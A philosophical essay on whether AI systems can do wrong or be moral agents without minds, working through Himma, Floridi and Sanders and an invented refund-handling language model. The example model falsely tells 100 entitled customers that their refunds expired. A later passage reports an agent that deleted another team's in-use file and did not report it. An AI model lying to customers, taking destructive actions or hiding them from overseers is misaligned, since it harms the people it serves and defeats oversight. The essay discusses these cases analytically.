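# Attributing wrongdoing to artificial agents without attributing mental states

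## Bad outcomes, wrong acts and blame

Philosophers who write about artificial moral agency ask whether computers and robots can do wrong, and whether people could sensibly hold them responsible for it. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) sort writers on the subject into two main camps. The standard view is that a moral agent must be rational, free and conscious, while functionalists think it only has to behave and react in the right ways. The best-known functionalists, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a position they call mind-less morality. Most people in both camps assume that machines feel nothing, but they disagree about how much that matters.

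Much of the disagreement depends on four things that people conflate in ordinary speech: a bad outcome, a wrong act, a blameworthy agent and a wronged victim.

An earthquake that flattens a town is a bad outcome and nothing more. People die, and nobody did anything wrong. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), the earthquake is a natural evil, meaning a bad state of affairs that no moral agent brought about through intention or negligence. Murder and lying are moral evils, because somebody did bring them about. ("Evil" in this broad sense covers anything bad, down to a toothache. There is also a narrow sense, in which people keep the word for atrocities and the people who commit them.)

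Now suppose a man leaves a restaurant in a stranger's black coat, which looks exactly like his own and hung on the next peg. He has taken something that belongs to somebody else, and he ought to give it back, probably with an apology. Few people would blame him. The usual philosophical description is that he did something wrong and has an excuse, where the excuse takes away the blame and leaves the wrongness where it was. *Being Fully Excused* casts doubt on this description. If the doubt is right, there is no such thing as faultless wrongdoing, and the man did nothing wrong in the first place. That would be bad news for anyone who thinks a program can do wrong without deserving blame, since such a program would be a faultless wrongdoer too. (It would be an odd one. The man would have been to blame had he known whose coat it was, and nothing comparable holds of a program that knows nothing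 at all.)

A car dealer is to blame for lying if he tells a buyer that a car has never been in a crash, knowing that it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most theories of moral responsibility share: a causal link between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the likely consequences, and freedom to choose. The dealer meets all three, but the man in the coat did not know the likely consequences.

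The dealer has also wronged somebody. If I stomp on your sand castle for fun, I have done wrong and I have also wronged you, because I owed it to you to leave it alone (de Kenessey 2019). Most wrongs have a victim in this sense, but the victim need not end up worse off. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017) discusses the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's case of somebody who lets himself into your house without damaging the lock and naps in your bed in clean, hypoallergenic pajamas. He leaves nothing of yours any worse, but many people would still say that he wronged you. Harm and wrong can therefore occur separately, as they do in the earthquake and the nap, so adding up the damage a machine causes will not by itself settle whether it did wrong.

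### Agents, patients and minds

A moral agent is, at a minimum, something that can do right and wrong. A moral patient is anything that can be acted on for good or evil. Adult humans are both, but *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some entities are only patients, such as a newborn baby, who can be wronged but cannot wrong anyone. Whether people can wrong a machine is therefore a separate question from whether a machine can do wrong.

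Software engineers use the word "agent" much more loosely than philosophers do, and their sense of it raises no question of rights or responsibilities. James Moor proposed four levels of ethical agent, which Misselhorn (2022) explains with examples in *Artificial Moral Agents*. An ethical impact agent just has good or bad effects, like a digital watch that gets its owner to an appointment on time. An implicit ethical agent has values built into its design, like a cockpit alarm that goes off when the ground is too close. An explicit ethical agent identifies the morally relevant facts and works out a decision from them, much as a chess program works out a move. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. When one philosopher says that machines are moral agents and another denies it, they may be talking about different levels.

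"Mind" is also ambiguous. It can mean having intentional states, which are mental states about something, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) gives the example of John, who drinks milk because he fears he is dehydrating and believes the milk will quench his thirst. His drinking is an action because this fear and belief explain it. If John blinks because sand got into his eye, the blink has a physical cause and is not an action.

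"Mind" can also mean phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) adopts the definition that a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Philosophers often separate consciousness from everything else a mind does by imagining a "zombie", a creature that works exactly as a human being does but feels nothing. It screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove but feels no pain. People who think the zombie still believes that the stove is hot accept that intentional states can exist without consciousness, and they will be much more willing to accept that machines can do wrong.

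### The standard account

Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, sets out the standard account in steps, beginning with the notion of an act. Only a being with intentional states performs acts, so people and dogs can act, but a tree growing leaves is not acting. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, reduces this step to two conditions: there is an intentional state, and that state causes a performance. Nothing so far excludes artifacts, and a sophisticated enough computer would be an agent if it met these conditions.

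A dog is an agent but not a moral agent. Moral agents are accountable for their behaviour under moral standards. (Himma uses "accountable" and "morally responsible" interchangeably, whereas Floridi and Sanders distinguish them.) For Himma, accountability requires two capacities beyond agency. One is free choice, which requires at least that the agent directly cause its own behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, B has not freely chosen what B then does.

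The other capacity Himma requires is knowledge of right and wrong. The agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, for instance that hurting people on purpose is wrong unless they have done something to warrant it. It must also notice which facts make a rule relevant, such as somebody pointing a loaded gun at a person's head, and apply the rule correctly in plain cases, for example by recognizing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone. Behdadi and Munthe quote Himma's definition of a moral agent as one that can make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases.

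That definition does not mention consciousness, but Himma argues that each of the capacities presupposes it. Free choice, for example, requires conscious deliberation. Himma also argues that praise and blame are rational responses only to a being that can feel something like pride or shame. It seems irrational to censure a thing that feels nothing, however sophisticated its computations. Himma still allows that a machine might be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and sufficiently like us.

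The argument from shame is about blame. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that scolding an unfeeling program is pointless. The program may still have done wrong, just as the man in the restaurant may have done wrong though nobody should scold him. To show that an unfeeling thing cannot do wrong at all, Himma needs the claim that choosing and moral understanding themselves require consciousness. Semler disputes that claim, arguing that something could act, have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without feeling anything.

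Coeckelbergh makes a more practical objection. Himma concedes that philosophers have yet to justify even the belief that other people are conscious, so if we must prove that a robot is conscious before we call it a moral agent, we will never be able to call any robot one. This seems right as an objection to using the account, but it doesn't show that the account is false, since a necessary condition can be very hard to check.

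### The refund agent

The refund agent is an invented case. A retailer answers refund requests with a language model that another firm developed. In one month, 1,000 customers claim $100 each and another 1,000 claim $20 each. All 2,000 are entitled to their refunds, but the model falsely tells 90 customers in the $100 group and 10 in the $20 group that their right to a refund has expired.

Nobody told the model to lie. The developer had adjusted it in training to produce short, agreeable conversations more often. The retailer had set a target for refund costs. The reviewer who checked the model's work read only complaints, so they would not have known about a customer who believed the message and gave up.

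The false messages went to 5 percent of the entitled customers but covered nearly 8 percent of the money claimed ($9,200 of $120,000), because the model turned away 9 percent of the large claims and only 1 percent of the small ones. A manager who found that a human clerk had this record would suspect the clerk of lying to save the company money. If the manager was right, there was a bad outcome, the clerk acted wrongly and deserves blame, and the clerk wronged each of the hundred customers, including any who saw through the message and eventually got their money. When the model sends the messages, there is still a bad outcome, but it is much less clear whether the model, or anyone else, acted wrongly, deserves blame or wronged the customers.

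### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes from three claims, each of them plausible when taken alone:

1. Some of what these models do is wrong.
2. Only something with a mind can do wrong.
3. These models have no mind.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. The first must mean that the model itself did wrong. Someone who calls the false refund messages wrong, but means only that the retailer did wrong in sending them, has rejected the first claim.

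Defenders of the standard account mostly give up the claim that the refund agent itself did wrong. Deborah Johnson, a leading defender, holds that a computer's behaviour is never action, because it isn't caused by beliefs or desires of the computer's own. Brey reserves moral agency for human beings and calls artifacts "moral factors", meaning that they influence what people do and how things turn out. On views like these, the refund agent is a bad product, badly supervised, and any wrong was done by humans. Tollon (2019), who ultimately argues for machine moral agency, describes the intuition behind these views in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*: we get angry with a phone when it "misbehaves", but on reflection we say that it malfunctioned. "Malfunction" doesn't fit the refund agent well, though, because its false message ended the conversation and saved the retailer $100, which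 served what both firms had asked for. It is also possible that no human involved meets the conditions for blame, which would leave a responsibility gap.

Floridi and Sanders give up the second claim. They think people can rightly regard an artificial agent as a source of evil without blaming it, since it has no psychology to blame. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) supports a similar position with a comparison to AlphaGo, the program that beat some of the world's best players at the board game Go. AlphaGo makes strong moves without insight into the game in the human sense, so perhaps a machine could have moral capacities in the same way. The paper does not treat the analogy as conclusive, and it leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility needs consciousness. One weakness of the analogy is that the strength of a Go move does not depend on who plays it, while the dispute is about whether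 an act can be wrong regardless of who or what performs it.

How bold it is to deny the third claim depends on what "mind" means. If a mind is a set of beliefs and aims, one can deny the claim without supposing that the refund agent feels anything. Misselhorn traces to Daniel Dennett the view that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps us predict it. In this sense, a chess program wants to win, and the refund agent may well want to keep costs down. Semler requires more than this for moral agency, and claims only that a system could meet the requirements without being conscious, not that any existing AI system does.

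If having a mind means having felt experience, denying the third claim means holding that the retailer's model is conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 50.22 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward consciousness in future AI systems, and 22.03 percent rejected or leaned against it. But a philosopher who accepts consciousness in future systems could still be confident that a program handling refunds today has no felt experience.

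Behdadi and Munthe would set the puzzle aside, because they think the argument over what moral agency is has done little to guide practice. They want philosophers to ask directly how far people should include machines in practices such as assigning responsibility. With the refund agent, that would mean deciding whether to retrain the model, who should pay the hundred customers and who should apologise to them, without first deciding whether the model did wrong. Who should apologise is the hard question, because people generally want an apology from whoever wronged them.

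## Levels of abstraction and when a program counts as an agent

If something can do evil without a mind, philosophers need a way to tell which mindless things act. An earthquake kills people without acting, and the same might be true of the refund agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders proposed a test for agency that doesn't refer to beliefs, desires or feelings, and Floridi restated it in *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014). The test applies to a thing under a particular description, so the same machine can be an agent under one description but not under another.

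### A car described three ways

Floridi explains the method through an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector, says that "it" has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage when not in use and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers with machines in his spare time, has noticed that the engine isn't the original, the paint is recent and the leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, says that the old engine used too much fuel, spare parts are expensive and the market value is stable. They are probably talking about a car, though it could be a motorcycle or even an aeroplane.

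Each of them attends to different features of the car. An observable is a variable that can take certain values, together with a statement of which feature it stands for. One of Anne's might be the number of previous owners, which has to be a whole number. A level of abstraction, or LoA, is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Anne's is roughly an owner's, Ben's a mechanic's and Carole's an insurer's. Analysing a system at an LoA produces a model of it, so there are three models of this one car, and all of them may be accurate. If Delia, a prospective buyer, wants to know everything Anne and Ben know, her LoA contains both of theirs. Floridi calls hers lower, or more concrete, because it includes observables that theirs leave out.

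The state of a system is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and a transition takes the system from one state to another. Floridi calls a transition external if it involves input from the environment or output to it, and internal if it involves neither. The classification depends on the level of abstraction. Someone who can observe a car's speed, but not its accelerator pedal or fuel consumption, will see it go from rest to 60 miles an hour without any input, and will class the change as internal. If they can also observe the pedal, they will class the same change as external, because the car is responding to the driver's foot. Leaving out observables can also make a system look random, because its next state may depend on them.

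At a very high LoA, an agent is anything that starts a change in its surroundings or exerts power over them. A person and an earthquake both qualify, so this level leaves out too much. Floridi and Sanders therefore add three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without directly responding to an interaction, which means it must have at least two states.
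- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A system that meets all three criteria at a given LoA is an agent at that LoA. "Autonomy" here involves much less than the free choice Himma requires of a moral agent, since any internal transition is enough. Many machines still fail the test. Floridi describes a hospital thermostat that reads the room temperature and the patients' condition and then controls the heater. It is interactive, but it changes only in response to readings, and no reading changes how it works. A rock watched on video for thirty seconds is not even interactive. Over a much longer period, it would count as interactive because one could see it erode.

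### The matchbox machine

The difference between changing state and changing the rules is easy to see in the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine (Menace), a machine that learns to play tic-tac-toe. Donald Michie described it in 1961 and built it out of matchboxes and beads.

Menace plays O. It has a matchbox for each position it can face on its turn, about 300 if one ignores rotations and reflections. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a legal play. The operator finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and puts an O where the bead indicates. After the game, the operator goes back to the boxes used, at most five. If Menace lost, the operator throws away the bead drawn from each box. After a draw, the operator replaces each drawn bead with two of the same colour, and after a win, with four.

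Suppose the box for the empty board contains two beads for each of the three possible openings (corner, edge and centre), so that each opening has a one in three chance. Menace draws a corner bead and wins. The box now has nine beads, five of them corner beads, and the chance of a corner opening next time is 56 percent. If Menace had lost, one of the five remaining beads would be a corner bead, and the chance would be 20 percent. After enough games, the random draw can no longer produce a losing play.

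Floridi considers Menace at three levels. Someone who watches a single game sees the board at each turn and the result. Menace responds to its opponent's plays, so it is interactive. It is also autonomous, because nothing on the board determines which play comes next. But one game gives no sign that Menace is learning, so at this level it isn't adaptive and isn't an agent.

Someone who watches a whole tournament sees Menace lose less and less often, and can use ordinary statistics to show that its way of choosing plays has changed. At this level of abstraction, Menace meets all three criteria and is therefore an agent.

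The last observer can see the boxes, the beads and the instructions for using them. The rule that seemed to change is now visible as a fixed rule for drawing beads from a changing stock. Floridi concludes that at this level Menace is still interactive and autonomous but no longer adaptive, so it is no longer an agent. The machine is the same as in the previous case, and the only difference is that this observer can see inside the boxes.

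### Two carers on camera

To get from agents to moral agents, Floridi imagines a hospital security camera that shows two carers, H and W. Both record facts about patients, make flexible decisions of their own, such as changing the temperature of a room, and revise their procedures when a treatment fails. They are therefore agents. He then supposes that H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is human and the other is artificial, and the question is whether anyone watching can tell which is which.

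Floridi calls an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil. An agent is a moral agent "if and only if it is capable of morally qualifiable action". Both H and W meet this condition. Floridi argues that anyone who can't tell them apart should accept that some artificial systems are moral agents.

*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that the three criteria do not include goal-directedness, although people usually build artificial systems to serve specific objectives. Floridi answers this kind of objection by saying that one could easily add goals as a fourth condition. H and W would both meet it, and someone watching through the camera would be no closer to knowing which of them was human.

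But a camera can leave out other things that matter morally. A camera in the restaurant would not have distinguished the man who took the wrong coat by mistake from a thief. Floridi would say that the mistake bears on whether the man is responsible, which is a separate question that comes up only after we have identified who or what did it. The argument from H and W depends on that separation. Someone who thinks a killing is wrong partly because of what the killer intended will say that the camera leaves out the most important fact about H, and being unable to tell the two carers apart won't change that person's mind.

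The definition is also broad. One of Floridi's examples is SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. Floridi counts it as an agent at a level of abstraction that includes data about the structure but not the workings of the paint. Since a timely warning could save lives, the paint on a bridge would seem to be a moral agent too. This isn't a contradiction, but it shows that "moral agent" here means something like "a source of good or evil that adapts", which is far less than Himma means by it.

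### The refund agent at three levels

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a text. Suppose the developer fixed the refund agent's weights before the retailer began using it, and the agent keeps no memory between conversations.

A customer sees one exchange of messages. At this level, the refund agent is plainly interactive, and it also counts as autonomous if it can give different answers to the same complaint. It waits for the customer to write before acting, but Menace also waits for its opponent, and Floridi counts Menace as autonomous because its plays are unpredictable at that level.

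Adaptability is harder to judge. If the customer asks for replies in Spanish, the model will keep replying in Spanish, which looks like a new rule. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) describes such learning within a conversation as behavioural adaptation "without parameter learning", meaning that the model's weights don't change. The model could also be described as just responding to a longer input that still contains the request. The criteria don't settle which description is right, because they don't specify whether the earlier conversation is part of the input or part of the model's experience. If it is part of the model's experience, the model counts as an agent.

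The retailer has logs covering many months. Reading them is like watching Menace play a tournament, but leads to the opposite conclusion. If the model wrongly turned away 9 percent of the $100 claims in the first month, it will wrongly turn away about 9 percent in the sixth, as long as the claims and its instructions stay much the same. Nothing one customer writes affects how it treats the next. Judged by these logs, the system isn't adaptive, and so isn't an agent. Menace would also have stopped being an agent if its operator had stopped adding and removing beads after the thousandth game.

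(Real deployments can be messier. The retailer might let the model keep notes on which messages ended earlier conversations quickly, and then it would adapt over the months. Or the developer might keep sending new versions trained on the retailer's logs. The refusal rate would drift, and the retailer could not tell from the logs alone whether the model was learning or people were replacing it.)

A researcher who can read the model's internals sees that its weights never change and that its replies depend on those weights, the conversation so far and some randomness. So the model is not adaptive for the researcher either. The refund agent therefore counts as an agent, if at all, only for the customer, who knows the least about it.

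The developer also observed the model during training, when its outputs led to changes in its weights. At a level of abstraction that covers all of training, the model did adapt, much as Menace did. But it sent the false messages after training, when it was no longer adapting.

### What happens when someone opens the box

Floridi accepts that whether a program counts as an agent depends on users' access to its code. Users of early software could read the code, so a level of abstraction that shows the code was appropriate for them. Companies now mostly keep their code from users. Floridi thinks the appropriate level for such software hides the code, and at that level a program that learns is an agent.

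It seems to follow that a company could end its program's agency by publishing the code. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, and if it fully succeeded, there might be no artificial agents left for anyone who had read the results. But a refund agent that learned from its customers would go on sending them the same false messages whether or not a researcher had finished studying it, so whether it is a source of evil can hardly depend on that research.

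People's impressions of machines do seem to change in roughly this way. *Limits of Autonomy* (Bryson, 2026) reports pilot results in which people understood a robot better and saw it as less autonomous when its workings were made transparent. The Menace verdict wrongly treats this change in perception as a change in whether the machine is an agent.

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use the same method against Floridi and Sanders. They compare the user's view of a program with its designer's, and imagine that a table controls the program's behaviour. If nothing can modify the table, the designer can see that the program differs from a human being. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. This argument applies directly to the refund agent, because fixed weights are a lot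 like an unmodifiable table. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf also consider a program that can rewrite its whole table and so meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, and they hold that its designer still has strong moral responsibility. This claim is compatible with mind-less morality, since a program can be a source of evil while somebody else is responsible for it.

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, are more worried about what a level of abstraction can leave out, and want descriptions of computer systems to keep them "tethered to humans". The customer's level leaves out the refund agent's developer, cost target and reviewer, so a customer who considers only that level may end up angry only with the software. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, add that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because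 this can shift blame onto an opaque neural network. These are reasons to be careful about when to call a program an agent, but they don't show that the description is false, since a program could be an agent even if calling it one benefits its maker.

Floridi has a good reply to the charge that the method makes every description as good as every other. He argues that we can rank levels by how well they serve the purpose of the analysis, for instance by how informative the resulting models are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. An insurer who described cars only by colour would be using a bad level for insurance.

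It does not establish which level is right for moral appraisal, though. If we rank levels by how much they explain, the level with the boxes open ranks above the tournament level, because it explains why Menace stopped losing, and at that level Menace isn't an agent. If we rank them by practical purpose, the ranking depends on the purpose. The messages are enough to identify which customers deserve refunds, but the retailer needs the logs to find the pattern in the refusals, and the developer may need to look inside the model to retrain it. Each level suits its task, but whether the program counts as an agent changes from one level to the next.

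Floridi requires that human beings, as the standard moral agents, qualify at any suitable level. This rules out the unfair comparison of a person seen from outside with a machine seen from inside. If a neuroscientist could list every state of a person's brain and the fixed rules by which it changes, the person would fail the test just as Menace did. But people also qualify as moral agents at a level that includes their intentions, and the refund agent may not. The requirement doesn't exclude that level, so Floridi needs a separate argument for leaving intentions out.

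*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) goes further and denies that there are any natural levels of abstraction. It criticizes the level Floridi and Sanders chose for morality as too artificial and too simple. The charge of artificiality need not trouble Floridi much, since people can have good reasons for choosing a level that isn't natural. The charge of simplicity is harder to answer because, as with H and W, whoever picks the observables has already settled a good part of the moral question.

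Floridi comes close to avoiding the problem about opening the code. After defining adaptability, Floridi remarks that if a system stores its rules as part of an internal state that the observer can see, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. Menace with its boxes open looks like such a system, yet Floridi says it isn't adaptive. The remark seems more sensible than that conclusion. Someone who watches the beads pile up learns how Menace changes its play, which is no reason to deny that it changes. If adaptability only requires that experience alter how a system behaves, a system doesn't stop being an agent when an observer understands how it works.

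The repair would make many simple machines count as adaptive. A lift that waits at whichever floor people used most yesterday has changed its behaviour through experience. The repair would therefore need a threshold for how much change is enough. The repair would also do little for the refund agent with fixed weights. The retailer and the researcher would still find that the agent learns nothing from one customer to the next, and this would now be a fact about the model, regardless of who observes it.

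### The octopus's arm

Other critics think the criteria are too easy to meet at any level. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's arm is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, and so meets all three criteria, but is not an agent. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. An arm can tell food from other things by touch and chemistry and react without input from the brain, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, nerves in the boneless arm determine where it bends. The arm also seems to store patterns of movement learned through experience.

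According to Figà-Talamanca, the arm lacks functional unity. We can call its movement "fetching" only because we see it bring food to the octopus's mouth. If a severed arm made the same movement, we could not say whether it was fetching, inspecting or just twitching. On this view, AI systems are in the same position. A self-driving car's software calculates routes, but it is "driving" only because a person wanted to go somewhere.

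Sailors are an obvious problem for this, because we often can't fully understand what a sailor is doing without knowing how the whole crew sails the ship. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can still describe each sailor's behaviour as intentional when we look at it alone, which we can't do with a compass or an AI system.

The reply is less convincing for language models than for compasses. "Your right to a refund has expired" is clear and false, and we can tell how it affects a customer without knowing the retailer's plans. But Figà-Talamanca also explains functional unity as the ability both to generate one's own goals and to pursue them. The refund agent probably fails that test, because its aims, short conversations and perhaps low costs, came from two firms. This argument is better, but it doesn't refute Floridi and Sanders by itself, since they could accept that the arm is an agent in their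 sense and deny that an agent needs goals of its own.

Enactivists, who ground agency in the way living things maintain themselves, set a higher standard. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports their three conditions. An agent must set its own boundary with its surroundings rather than have an observer draw it. Its norms must come from what it needs to keep existing, and it must actively regulate its exchanges with the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros have applied these conditions to current large language models and concluded that the models are not agents. The first condition is almost the reverse of Floridi's method, which starts with an observer choosing a level of abstraction.

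### Agency without intelligence

Floridi still uses the three criteria and now thinks they describe what is new about AI. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, an editorial on ChatGPT, Floridi (2023) wrote, "We have liberated agency from intelligence". On this view, language models process the form of texts without grasping their meaning, yet they act successfully and can learn to do better. A sea wave, in Floridi's example, changes the beach but can't learn to change it in a better way. People had previously seen successful action combined with learning only in animals, in one another and in the gods and spirits they believed in.

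Floridi develops the idea in his 2025 book *La differenza fondamentale* ("The Fundamental Difference"). According to Montanucci (2026), the book argues that AI systems are agents because they are interactive, autonomous and adaptive, but that their agency differs fundamentally from ours because they have no intentionality or consciousness and don't set their own purposes. Campedelli notes that Floridi now calls this "Artificial Agency" and distinguishes it from the purposefulness of living things, from mechanical determinism and from human intention. This makes the octopus objection less pressing, since Floridi and Figà-Talamanca now agree that AI systems don't generate their own goals, though they disagree about whether to call such systems agents.

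In a 2025 interview with Public Seminar, Floridi compared AI with a dishwasher. A visitor who finds clean dishes can't tell from them whether Floridi or the machine did the washing, or how it was done. This is in slight tension with the example of H and W, where the viewer's inability to tell the carers apart was supposed to matter. The two are consistent if the hospital argument is only about who or what produced the good or evil, and not about what the producer is like. But then the argument is a proposal to use the term "moral agent" in a way that ignores the carers' internal differences, not a discovery that machines have a capacity we thought only humans had.

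Learning also distinguishes the refund agent from the wave, because training shaped what the agent does. But all of that learning took place before the agent dealt with any customers, so one customer's experience won't improve how it treats the next unless a person changes it.

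## Damage, thresholds and artificial evil

Menace passes Floridi and Sanders's test for agency, but it only plays tic-tac-toe. Saying that an agent has done evil also requires an account of evil, which Floridi and Sanders had published three years before the test, in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (2001). They define evil by the damage an action does, or could do, to whoever or whatever it affects, so an agent can do evil without having any motives.

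### Damage to a patient

Floridi and Sanders model actions on object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects that hold their own data and procedures. One object affects another by sending it a message, which triggers some of the other's procedures. In the moral case, an agent sends a message that changes the state of a patient. The size of the change also depends on the patient. For example, a customer who is told "Your right to a refund has expired" loses $100 if they believe it, but a few minutes if they know better and complain.

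Floridi and Sanders define an evil action as one or more messages from an agent that damage the patient's welfare "severely and unnecessarily", or that can do so. A false refund message could therefore be evil even if the customer didn't believe it. Necessary surgery isn't evil, although it damages people. Floridi and Sanders consider annihilation the worst damage. They write "damage" because they think "harm" suggests a creature with a nervous system, and they don't want to assume that every patient has one.

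The word "severely" excludes most of what people complain about in software. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents of AI agents misbehaving that users reported in public posts, nearly all with a rating of the harm. Of these incidents, 3.4 percent were rated severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Another 17.1 percent took real effort or money to recover from, and almost all the rest were minor or negligible. So between about one in thirty and one in five of these incidents could meet the definition of evil, depending on how bad "severe" has to be. These are users' own accounts, and people probably post more readily about serious harm than about minor harm. The refund agent is a borderline case, because losing $100 is severe for some customers and trivial for others.

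### Actions first, agents second

On this account, evil belongs first to actions. An agent is evil only because of what it does, and its intentions, if it has any, are evil only because they lead or could lead to evil actions. Most people would instead say that a poisoning is evil because the poisoner was malicious. Floridi and Sanders think that a definition of evil limited to conscious and wilful acts covers only moral evil.

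One reason to start with actions is that it's hard to say how many evil actions make an agent evil. If most of an agent's actions must be evil, someone has to count them, and there are probably infinitely many it might perform. One could count only what the agent did between two dates, or predict what it will probably do next, but Floridi and Sanders see difficulties with both. Requiring a majority also seems too strict, because even a murderer leaves most people unharmed, just as the refund agent didn't mislead 95 percent of the entitled customers. Later in the paper, they use a more sensible standard, on which an agent is derivatively evil if it is a regular source of evil actions.

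They also think of evil as a relation between an agent, an action and the patient's welfare, not as a sort of substance that the agent passes to the patient. On this view, no object is evil in itself, and they conclude that an agent's evil actions don't entitle anyone to abuse the agent.

### Four kinds of agent

Floridi and Sanders point out that technology keeps moving the boundary between natural and moral evil. A death from smallpox was once a natural evil. Today it would be a moral one, because people have eradicated the disease and somebody would have had to let it back out. But some evils seem to fit neither category. A patient dies because traffic delayed the ambulance. A monitor restarts in the middle of an operation because its software conflicts with another program. Floridi and Sanders think that people who call such things bad luck or technical incidents are just admitting ignorance.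 They propose a third category, artificial evil, and base it on a table of four kinds of agent:

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous** | a person, an animal | a web bot, a software virus, a robot |
| **Not autonomous** | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, inflation, pollution |

An artificial agent is one that would never have existed without people. An autonomous agent has some control over its own states and actions, responds to its environment, and pursues its own goals without direct intervention from other agents. This definition is more demanding than the 2004 sense of "autonomy", which doesn't mention goals. The refund agent probably still counts as autonomous. A strict reading would exclude it because its aims came from two firms, but Floridi and Sanders list software viruses as autonomous, and a virus gets its aims from whoever wrote it.

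Moral evil comes from autonomous natural agents who are responsible for it, which in practice means people. Natural evil comes from things like floods, and also from people and animals who aren't responsible for the damage they do, such as a healthy carrier who unknowingly spreads a disease. Artificial evil comes from anything in the right-hand column. (If the man who took the wrong coat did any evil at all, it was natural evil, in the same category as an earthquake's.)

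Artificial evil differs from natural evil because the agents that produce it exist only through human ingenuity. It is harder to distinguish from moral evil, since people make these machines and so may be to blame for whatever the machines do, just as some people blame God for earthquakes. Floridi and Sanders consider replying that we call earthquakes natural evils, not divine ones. They admit that this reply is weak, because what we call an evil doesn't settle who is to blame for it.

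Floridi and Sanders's better reply depends on autonomy. They accept that artificial evil is really moral evil in the case of pollution, which depends directly on what people do. They argue that an autonomous program is different because its behaviour follows rules that its makers don't control. They compare the makers to parents, whom we may partly blame for something their child did but don't normally hold guilty of the child's crimes.

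The comparison between developers and parents works best for parents of adult children, who can answer for their own crimes. Nobody can transfer the blame to a program in the same way, because programs aren't responsible for anything, as Floridi and Sanders agree. A toddler is a closer match, and shopkeepers expect parents to stop a toddler from breaking things. Developers also have more control over a model than parents have over a child, since they choose what to reward in training and can test the model before anyone uses it.

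Floridi and Sanders add that some programs make random choices, and that someone who gives you a coin is hardly responsible for what you decide by tossing it. That is true of ordinary coins, but nobody would accept randomness as an excuse from an engineer who built a ventilator that used a coin toss each night to determine whether it kept running.

Floridi and Sanders could make a more modest claim, that a program can do damage for which no person is to blame. Even this conflicts with the view of the philosopher John Kekes, who holds that evil actions always reflect badly on the agent. Kekes extends responsibility to people who never freely chose to do evil, which requires giving up the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do. Floridi and Sanders keep the principle and conclude that some evil is "gratuitous", meaning that nobody who caused it deserves blame. Their example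 is a pet, which can cause many kinds of damage but lacks the intelligence and freedom that blame requires.

### Better and worse states

Applying the definition requires judging when a patient is worse off, which is often easy if the patient is a person but much harder if it is a computer system. Floridi and Sanders had already suggested a method in *Two papers on the foundations of computer ethics* (2000), which describes evil actions as those that increase an "entropy ordering".

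The state of an information environment is the value of all its data, including its software. People rank these states as better or worse, and this ranking is the entropy ordering, with worse states higher up. An action is a set of possible transitions of the environment from a state *s* to a state *s′*. It is evil if *s′* is worse than *s* in at least one of these transitions, and good otherwise.

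Floridi and Sanders contrast a virus that deletes useful data with garbage collection, which clears data that a program can no longer reach. Both turn used storage into unused storage. But people consider losing useful data a change for the worse and recovering wasted space a change for the better, so only the virus does evil.

Suppose a computer holds ten files, and its programs can still reach seven of them. A command that deletes only unreachable files can never remove any of the seven, so it is provably good. A command that deletes the oldest file is evil, because the oldest file might be one of the seven. One such case refutes the claim that the command is good, even if it usually removes junk.

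The term "entropy" comes from thermodynamics, where it measures disorder. Floridi and Sanders say that no judgement is needed there, because any increase counts as bad. In a computer system, somebody has to decide what counts as worse, and people can disagree. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. An agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The store improved if its states are ranked only by free space, but the team that was using the file would rank them differently.

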